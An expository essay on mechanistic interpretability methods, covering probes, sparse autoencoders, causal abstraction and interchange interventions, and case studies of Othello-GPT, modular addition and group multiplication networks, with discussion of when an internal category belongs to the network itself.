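Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. They label a set of sentences and record the activation vector h for each at some layer. A simple probe then computes

P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b and σ are a bias and a squashing function, as in Network A. Training adjusts w and b until the probe's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then try the probe on new sentences.

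The probe can only sort sentences by the property in the labels. If the model sorts them differently, a poor score won't reveal how, and a good score may mean only that the two ways of sorting usually agree. (Researchers who studied a network trained on the board game Othello had to change their own description of the board before simple probes worked well.)

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates each activation vector a as a combination of directions from a large learned dictionary:

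a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and the f in front of it is the strength of that feature on this input. Training keeps the following total as low as possible, averaged over many inputs:

‖a − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ)‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|)

The squared term measures how far the approximation is from the real activations. The other term penalizes the use of features, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then name the features from the passages on which they are active, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or have another language model name them.

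Researchers choose a human concept before they train a probe, but with a sparse autoencoder they apply concepts after training, when they name the features it has found. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that people may project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar structure when they name features. They compare this to the automatic sorting of documents by topic, where a label can make an arbitrary cluster look meaningful. As with a probe, finding a feature with a sparse autoencoder doesn't by itself show that the network uses it, because the formula used to train the autoencoder doesn't include the network's output.

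### Information, use and error

In machine learning, people often call any internal activation a "representation". The philosopher Jacqueline Harding uses the word more strictly in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and describes an experiment for each. Under these conditions, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

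A probe tests for information. Let Z be the property, here whether the subject is singular or plural. The information that the activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

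To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers change its activations so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model uses that information, it should get worse at matching verbs to their subjects. For example, after "the man with the children", it might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the change, and about 50 per cent each afterwards. If it instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention has damaged something other than the information about number.

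The test for misrepresentation starts from a model's mistake. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT is treating "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher shifts the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't rise, the mistake has some other source, or the researcher has changed the wrong layer.

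Some researchers don't think a state must be able to misrepresent something to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her attributions less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purpose of identifying beliefs. But without the criterion, it's hard to see how anyone could use a representation to explain a failure, and explaining failures is one of Harding's main reasons for studying these models.

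The experiments are also hard to carry out. To remove information about number, a researcher has to know how the later layers use it, and a probe is only a stand-in for those layers. Harding would therefore want the removal to work against every plausible probe. She suggests counting only the smallest linear probes that succeed, but regards the full list of conditions for plausibility as an open problem. The same activations carry information about many other properties. If removing information about number also disrupts the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar, a worse answer doesn't show that the model was using number. Researchers can only check for side effects on properties they have thought of, and Harding expects that some relevant properties won't at first seem to match any existing concept.

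### Swapping sums between inputs

Harding's tests examine one property at a time, whereas causal abstraction can be used to test a whole algorithm. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The network might add a and b first and then c, or it might add b and c first and then a. Both procedures always give the right answer, so we can't tell from the network's ordinary outputs which one it follows.

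An interchange intervention can test whether a site inside a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, holds a + b or b + c. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then rerun the base input with the activations at that site replaced by those from the source run. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7). If the site holds a + b, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds c = 3 from the base to output 12. If the site holds b + c, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds a = 1 from the base to output 13.

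| What the site holds | Value from the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | none | 6 |
| c | 7 | 10 |
| a + b | 9 | 12 |
| a + c | 11 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 16 |

An output of 12 therefore rules out b + c, but 13 would leave open whether the site holds b + c or a + c. The source (4, 6, 8) would separate all three partial sums. In their own illustration, Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6), which gives 12 for all three, so that swap alone couldn't decide between them. They require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9 that is a million pairs, and in larger problems researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

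accuracy = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap ÷ pairs tested

Millière and Buckner describe a score of 100 per cent as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate.

This test can also correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from a probe. A probe might read c from the site that holds a + b, because traces of c happen to be there. But if the output after the swap is 12, the network isn't taking c from that site.

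Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT got 88 per cent of these problems right, and one with an older design got 46 per cent. The researchers took their candidate algorithms from a logical theory that compares matching phrases in the two sentences. Interchange tests showed that the BERT-based network partly followed this structure, but gave no evidence that the other network did. The theory's concepts thus helped explain why one network did better.

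A network can spread a sum across many activations instead of storing it in particular units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, includes swaps of such quantities. Researchers usually rotate the activation space, swap some of the new coordinates and rotate back. They train the rotation so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on a real version of the addition example. They trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it perfectly added three numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In between, a + b fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model reads from left to right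 and has seen a, but not c, when it processes b, but no partial sum fitted fully. They concluded that a layer holds different quantities for different inputs, and proposed explanations that switch between algorithms depending on the input.

The hypothesis that the site holds the complete total fitted perfectly at every layer, even those where the model had not yet added anything. This happened because a swap that replaces everything relevant to the answer makes the model output the source's total, whatever the model has computed so far. An explanation can therefore score perfectly while leaving out all the steps.

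### Do networks contain explanations?

A network that adds a, b and c gives the same output whether it adds a and b first or b and c first. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. A behaviourally faithful explanation can therefore be wrong about how the network reached its outputs.

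They think the steps have something definite to match. A network that handles new inputs well has picked up regularities from its training data, and they call an ideal account of the resulting internal structure an "ur-explanation". In their view, trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They admit that some of these will be uninteresting, since a network may have memorised answers or rely on a set of unreliable rules of thumb.

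On their definition, mechanistic interpretability seeks explanations with four properties:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, not the chatbot or other software around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process step by step from input to output.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong.

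The model-level condition limits what such explanations can cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the surrounding system, not the language model, acts in the world. If so, a mechanistic explanation covers the probabilities behind a refusal, but someone still has to connect them to the act of refusing.

Saying that a network contains explanations also uses the word "explanation" loosely. A clock's gears don't explain the time on its face until someone describes how they turn the hands. Likewise, a network contains the steps of its computation, but the description of those steps has to come from outside the network.

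Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this later in the same paper. They call the hope of understanding AI systems in the systems' own terms, free of human bias, "unfortunate", and argue that every explanation includes some of the interpreter's theory. Their main example is sparse autoencoders, whose users assume that features lie along directions and that few are active at once. Some designs discard weak features, on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. The best explanation also depends on the interpreter's purposes, because guaranteeing safety requires more precision than steering a model roughly.

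These two positions are compatible. A researcher needs the idea of a partial sum to test for one, just as an observer needs the concept of barter to look for exchanges, but the network can still output 13 after the swap when she expected 12. Its behavior therefore doesn't depend on her theory, even though her description of it does. This argument works only if the tests rule out most wrong theories, and on small networks they often don't.

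### 45,000 explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list its circuits, the subsets of units and connections that link inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly on their own. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, wherever its activations allowed this. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

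Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we read 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we read only 2 as true. Both readings fit all the activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that matched them. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking whether at least one input is true and then excluding the case where both are, or checking for "only the first" and "only the second" and accepting either. The researchers found 159 ways to map their two algorithms onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each.

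As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of having many explanations might disappear in large language models, though they think anyone who expects this has to show why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

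Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets engineers predict and control a network. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. But a researcher who wants to know which distinctions a network draws can't settle the question with thousands of incompatible explanations. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

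### When the mapping does the work

Interchange tests depend on a mapping between the network's activations and the quantities in the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations at each layer could lead to any output.

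The addition example shows roughly why. If every input leaves different activations, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input numbers from them. It can then add a and b itself and sort the activations by the sum, whether or not the network ever computes that sum. After a swap, it can pick whichever activations lead to the output that the algorithm predicts, so the test succeeds.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models from the openly available Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Using non-linear mappings, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also found mappings for the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

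Going back to linear mappings avoids the problem, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear test may miss distinctions that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil raises a similar difficulty, since the pupil's answers up to 1000 fit any number of rules.

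In their experiments, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect score as training went on. A simple mapping may therefore be evidence that the computation comes from the network and not from the researcher, and a model with random weights is a useful comparison.

### Would another sparse autoencoder find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders face a similar difficulty. If training only had to reproduce the activations, any reversible mixture of the features would give exactly the same error. Joshi and colleagues give the example of one feature for speech and another for music, which an equally good solution could replace with two blends of speech and music. Training also penalizes the use of features, which excludes many of these alternatives, but different dictionaries can still have similar totals of error and penalty.

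The sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features, can also favour a feature that the network doesn't use as a unit. Suppose a network encodes speech along one direction and music along another at right angles to it, and a recording contains both at strength 1. A dictionary with only those two directions incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for this recording. If the dictionary also has a direction halfway between them, a single feature of strength √2 reproduces the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41. An autoencoder with room in its dictionary might therefore learn a feature for speech with music. Someone reading the examples could easily name this feature, but the calculation is the same whether or not the network has such a category.

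Two autoencoders that start from different random weights may therefore learn different features. A convincing name for a feature isn't much reassurance either. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic descriptions of features scored well even on random structure, and other work in which probes built on such features failed when the type of input changed. They think these failures show that the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new inputs, not that researchers should abandon the method.

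A sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. If these differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The stability of a feature found with this method therefore depends partly on which differences the researchers included.

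### Claims that go further than the evidence

To sort out what different experiments show, Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to refusal, it has three rungs:

1. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that one can read refusal off that layer.
2. An intervention that changes how often a model refuses shows that the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model.
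3. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it in fact answered.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic about changes to specific activations, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with those activations altered. A claim that the model would have refused *if it had recognised the danger* is harder to test, because researchers have to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising danger.

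In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half as saying more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, and the result depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. A second check of 30 items showed a similar pattern, though the counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu object that researchers report a good test score as if it established the explanation, when a rival explanation might score just as well.

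The scores can also mislead. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually report a single figure, which depends on the inputs they sampled and the interventions they chose. In tests that included GPT-2 small, Asiaee's statistical method confirmed some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

### When is a category the network's own?

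Researchers don't have to find a category in the network before they think of it. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. The observer thinks of using a magnet, but the filings were already different before the test.

Researchers can even train their own categories into a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network so that its internal states behave like the variables of a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions. If the training succeeds, the network depends on the algorithm's distinctions, even though people chose them.

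How much the result depends on the analyst's choices matters more. There is a good case for calling a + b the adder's own category if swaps succeed on inputs that weren't used to fit the mapping, the same kind of mapping fails on a network with random weights, and b + c and a + c fail where a + b succeeds. Finding the same quantity by another method would strengthen the case. The direction that Zhao and colleagues called "harmfulness" has passed part of this test, since it behaved differently from the refusal direction. Researchers would still need to test it on harmless requests that sound alarming, and harmful ones that don't, to rule out that it represents alarming language.

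The unit with activations 0, 1 and 2 is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues propose that an internal component has a definite meaning only to the extent that all the equally good solutions agree on it. OR and AND set different thresholds, but both apply them to the number of true inputs, so the unit might represent a count. If the next layer responds in the same way to 1 and 2, however, the network depends only on whether at least one input is true, and OR is the better description. Researchers therefore have to look at what the rest of the network does with the unit's activations, as well as the activations themselves.

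Even then, the standard for what counts as a mistake may not come from the network, just as it didn't come from Wittgenstein's machine. Harding's third test is whether a correction improves the output, and she has to stipulate the task that defines an improvement. If the adder gives 7 for (1, 2, 3), experiments might show that it used a + b and that one activation was too high, but 7 is a mistake only because people trained the network to add or are using it to add.

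## Three small networks and the concepts used to explain them

Researchers who train a small network to add or to follow the rules of a board game know the right answers in advance and can list most of the concepts an explanation might need. Three cases from 2022 and 2023 have become standard examples. In each, the explanation changed when someone described the same kind of network with a different concept.

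### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't show directly what the board looks like.

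Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the moves, as a sequence of tokens, and learned to predict the next one. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

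They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe mislabelled 20.4 per cent of squares, while a probe with a hidden layer mislabelled 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation is non-linear "in an essential way".

A probe with a hidden layer can do some computing itself, so the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this warning. However, when Li and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, it mislabelled about a quarter of the squares. They also picked a disc, changed the network's activations until the probe's output for that disc switched to the opposite colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12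 mistakes on average, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda came to doubt the non-linear account. He noticed units that were active on every other move. One responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 at odd moves, and to the opposite colours at even moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so it might be tracking whose disc is on a square rather than the disc's colour.

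Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this on the network that Li and colleagues had trained. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the side whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the other side. Their best results for each kind of probe were:

| Probe | Categories | Squares labelled correctly |
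|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The reason is that whether a disc is black or white follows an XOR pattern. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the side to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. A linear rule would need numbers α, β and γ that make αm + βt + γ positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

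| m | t | Colour | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black | α + β + γ > 0 |
| −1 | −1 | black | −α − β + γ > 0 |
| 1 | −1 | white | α − β + γ < 0 |
| −1 | 1 | white | −α + β + γ < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black gives γ > 0, and adding the two for white gives γ < 0, so no such rule exists. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe learned to extract "mine" and whose turn it was, then combine them. If so, the probe computed part of the answer, but only the last and easiest step.

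The linear description also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations through many small steps guided by their probe. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for the chosen square at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. They also found attention heads that took information only from the current side's moves, and others that took it only from the opponent's.

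### What later work on Othello-GPT added

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks and found nearly the same gap in probe accuracy, about 76 per cent for colours and 99.5 per cent for "mine" and "yours". They also found that a single-layer network encodes the distinction without using it. This network predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but changing the encoded board didn't change the predicted moves in the expected way. Interventions in the last two layers of the eight-layer network also lacked the expected effect, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there.

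Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well one could guess the board without working out any captures. A classifier given only which player had placed each disc labelled 80 per cent of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent in Garg's analysis, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network had computed any changes of colour. For "mine" and "yours", a classifier given the same information scored 81 per cent, while the linear probe scored 99 per cent. This gap strengthens the case that the network tracks captures and encodes the result relative to the side to move.

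Research since 2023 has mostly kept this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises it as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the thirtieth move, correct predictions often appear in an earlier layer than the fully correct board does. The board is filling up by then, so a cruder rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Changing the encoded board late in the game still changes the predictions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

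*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the research to seven language models trained on Othello games. Its method matched the models' internal states to positions on the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without any examples that paired the two. The result makes it less likely that Othello-GPT was a fluke. But the paper's main experiments don't compare "mine" and "yours" with black and white, so they don't show whether all seven models encode the same distinction.

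Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and Nanda compares the work to studying an alien brain. But the concept that worked came from the game itself. As Hazineh and colleagues point out, the rules of Othello already distinguish a player's own discs from the opponent's, so "mine" and "yours" are participants' concepts as much as "black" and "white" are. The researchers had first chosen the wrong one of the game's concepts.

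The word "mine" also suggests more than the experiments show. Othello-GPT predicts moves for each side in turn and has no discs of its own. "Same colour as the side to move" would describe the internal category just as well, without implying that the network has a point of view.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In the second case, the network adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 and 20 make 120, so the answer is 7. This works like a clock, on which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

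Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

The method they found places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network's input layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point at angle wa, and does the same for b. The middle of the network then combines them according to the school identities for adding angles:

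cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. Multiplying and adding once more gives

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This is largest when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

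With one frequency the lead is tiny. If k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so the score for c is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where αₖ is the weight the network gives to each frequency. If all five weights were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

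This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

The formula also helped explain the network's training. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage and found that the circular method had been developing steadily before accuracy suddenly jumped. The jump came when training removed the answers the network had memorised.

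### Does the network have the concept of a cosine?

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves using 56 frequencies and a constant, so finding waves in the network doesn't by itself show that it works with them. But most lists need nearly all of the frequencies, and this network needed only five. The researchers chose to look for waves, but that choice didn't determine how few frequencies the network would need.

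Using cosines doesn't show that the network has the concept of a cosine. Its input layer is a table with one row for each number from 0 to 112, and the network can't work out the cosine of an angle that isn't in the table. Turning the axes would also change the cosines and sines while leaving the points themselves the same. Millière and Buckner say that the trigonometric functions implement a method that, conceptually, represents numbers as rotations and combines them. On that description, the network's internal category is a position on a circle, and cosines are one way for an analyst to describe that position.

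An unsuitable choice of waves can hide this kind of structure. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply with remainders seemed to need every frequency, and concluded that multiplication used a less interpretable method than addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those researchers had used waves suited to addition. Consider multiplication with remainders after dividing by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3:

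| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3, which are 3² and 3³, and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. If we order the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the networks use only a few frequencies.

The order of the exponents comes from the mathematics of multiplication, and nobody fitted it to the activations. This matters because a researcher who was free to reorder the numbers could make almost anything look simple. The non-linear mappings of Sutter and colleagues, which fit any algorithm to untrained networks, show that this risk is real. The same simplicity under an arbitrary order would have been much weaker evidence.

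The account of addition doesn't cover every network that adds. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn a method that doesn't rely on the trigonometric identities. One such method, nicknamed the "pizza", uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle; the method described above is called the "clock". *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The circle therefore seems to result more from the task than from the design of one network, though networks combine points on it in different ways.

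### Shuffling five cards

Addition with remainders forms a group, a set whose members combine in pairs to give another member of the set. One member changes nothing, as 0 does in addition, and each member has a member that undoes it. When three members are combined, the bracketing doesn't affect the result. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group. If a and b are two of these rearrangements, ab means doing b first and then a, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

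Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine members of several groups, including this one. They explained the results with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that replaces the members of a group with matrices, or grids of numbers. (This sense of "representation" has nothing to do with information or error.) If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the matrices must satisfy

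ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

so that multiplying matrices gives the same result as combining shuffles. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it and then doing b and a puts every card back where it was. The trace is highest for the shuffle that changes nothing, so the right answer wins.

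For addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is twice the earlier formula. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the trigonometric method is a special case of theirs. They think the different frequencies are better understood as different matrix versions of the same group.

For the five cards, a family of matrices called the standard representation has a trace equal to the number of cards left in place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. Another family, the sign representation, gives 1 for a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. In the main network, these two families accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and the other four that Chughtai and colleagues tested contributed nothing. As with addition, the simplified scores were more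 accurate than the network's own, with 70 per cent less error on unseen pairs.

### Matrices or cosets?

Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained such networks differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the top card on top. Following each of these with the same further shuffle gives a coset of the subgroup. One coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to second place, another the 24 that move it to third, and so on. Five cosets cover all 120 shuffles.

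A network can use cosets to combine shuffles without multiplying matrices. Suppose it has to determine whether ab takes the top card to the bottom. Say b moves the top card to position i, and a moves the card in position j to the bottom. One hidden unit can compute i − j and another j − i, with each outputting 0 if its result is negative. Both output 0 only if i equals j, in which case the top card ends up at the bottom. Each unit's output depends only on which cosets a and b are in.

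The output scores alone are not enough to distinguish these two accounts. Suppose a network gives each possible answer one point for every card that answer puts in the right place. The right answer gets five points, and an answer with two cards swapped gets three. Each score is one more than the trace of the standard representation, so the scores would fit the matrix formula perfectly even if the network had only compared the positions of cards.

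Finding the matrices in the network's input tables doesn't settle the question either. One can write a shuffle as a five-by-five grid, with a 1 wherever the shuffle moves the card in one position to another and a 0 everywhere else. Each number shows whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset, so a researcher who finds this grid has found both matrices and cosets.

The evidence has to come from the hidden units. A unit that responds to cosets of this kind responds the same way to all 24 shuffles in a coset, so the shuffle a can contribute at most five different values to it across all 120 possibilities. A unit that responds to an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries could receive a different value for each shuffle. Units that respond to cosets therefore favour Stander and colleagues' account and give reason to doubt that the network multiplies whole matrices.

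Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found both of these contradictory explanations too incomplete to support a useful proof. So a rival account can be right about an error in the original and still be incomplete.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since tried to describe both clocks and pizzas using cosets. A group with a prime number of members, such as 59 or 113, has no subgroups except itself and the single member that changes nothing, so it has no useful cosets, but it does have approximate cosets. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, the activity of the units in one cluster repeats 15 times around the circle, or about every 3.93 numbers. A unit that is strongly active for some number is therefore also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it.

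Each cluster of units narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about when remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

According to the paper, this pattern appears in both clocks and pizzas, though they still differ at a lower level. In Marr's terms, the unification describes the algorithm more coarsely, which is useful for predicting which answers a network will confuse. Predicting what happens after changing a single unit still requires knowing whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

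### When a change of concept matters

A change of concept corrects a mistake only if it changes what we should expect to see. Calling the addition network's states cosines, rotations or matrices makes no difference to any experiment, so we can choose between these descriptions only by convenience. Replacing "black" with "mine", however, changes the direction in which one has to push the activations to flip a disc, and replacing matrices with cosets changes which shuffles should produce the same response in a hidden unit. In both cases the prediction could have turned out to be false, which is the best reason for saying that the category belongs to the network as well as to the analyst.

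In all three cases, though, the rules of Othello or the theory of groups gave researchers a short list of concepts to try. Even so, it took a second team to try "mine" and "yours". Researchers have no comparable rules or theory for refusals, or for most of what a large language model does, so a failed linear probe leaves many more possibilities open. The network may not represent the distinction, it may encode it non-linearly, or the researcher may have the wrong concept.

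Nanda also mentions that Othello is far simpler than language or the world and has a correct solution. He adds that Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than its task requires, while a language model never has enough for everything it could usefully learn. The language model may therefore have to compromise in ways that a small network doesn't, making its internal categories less tidy.

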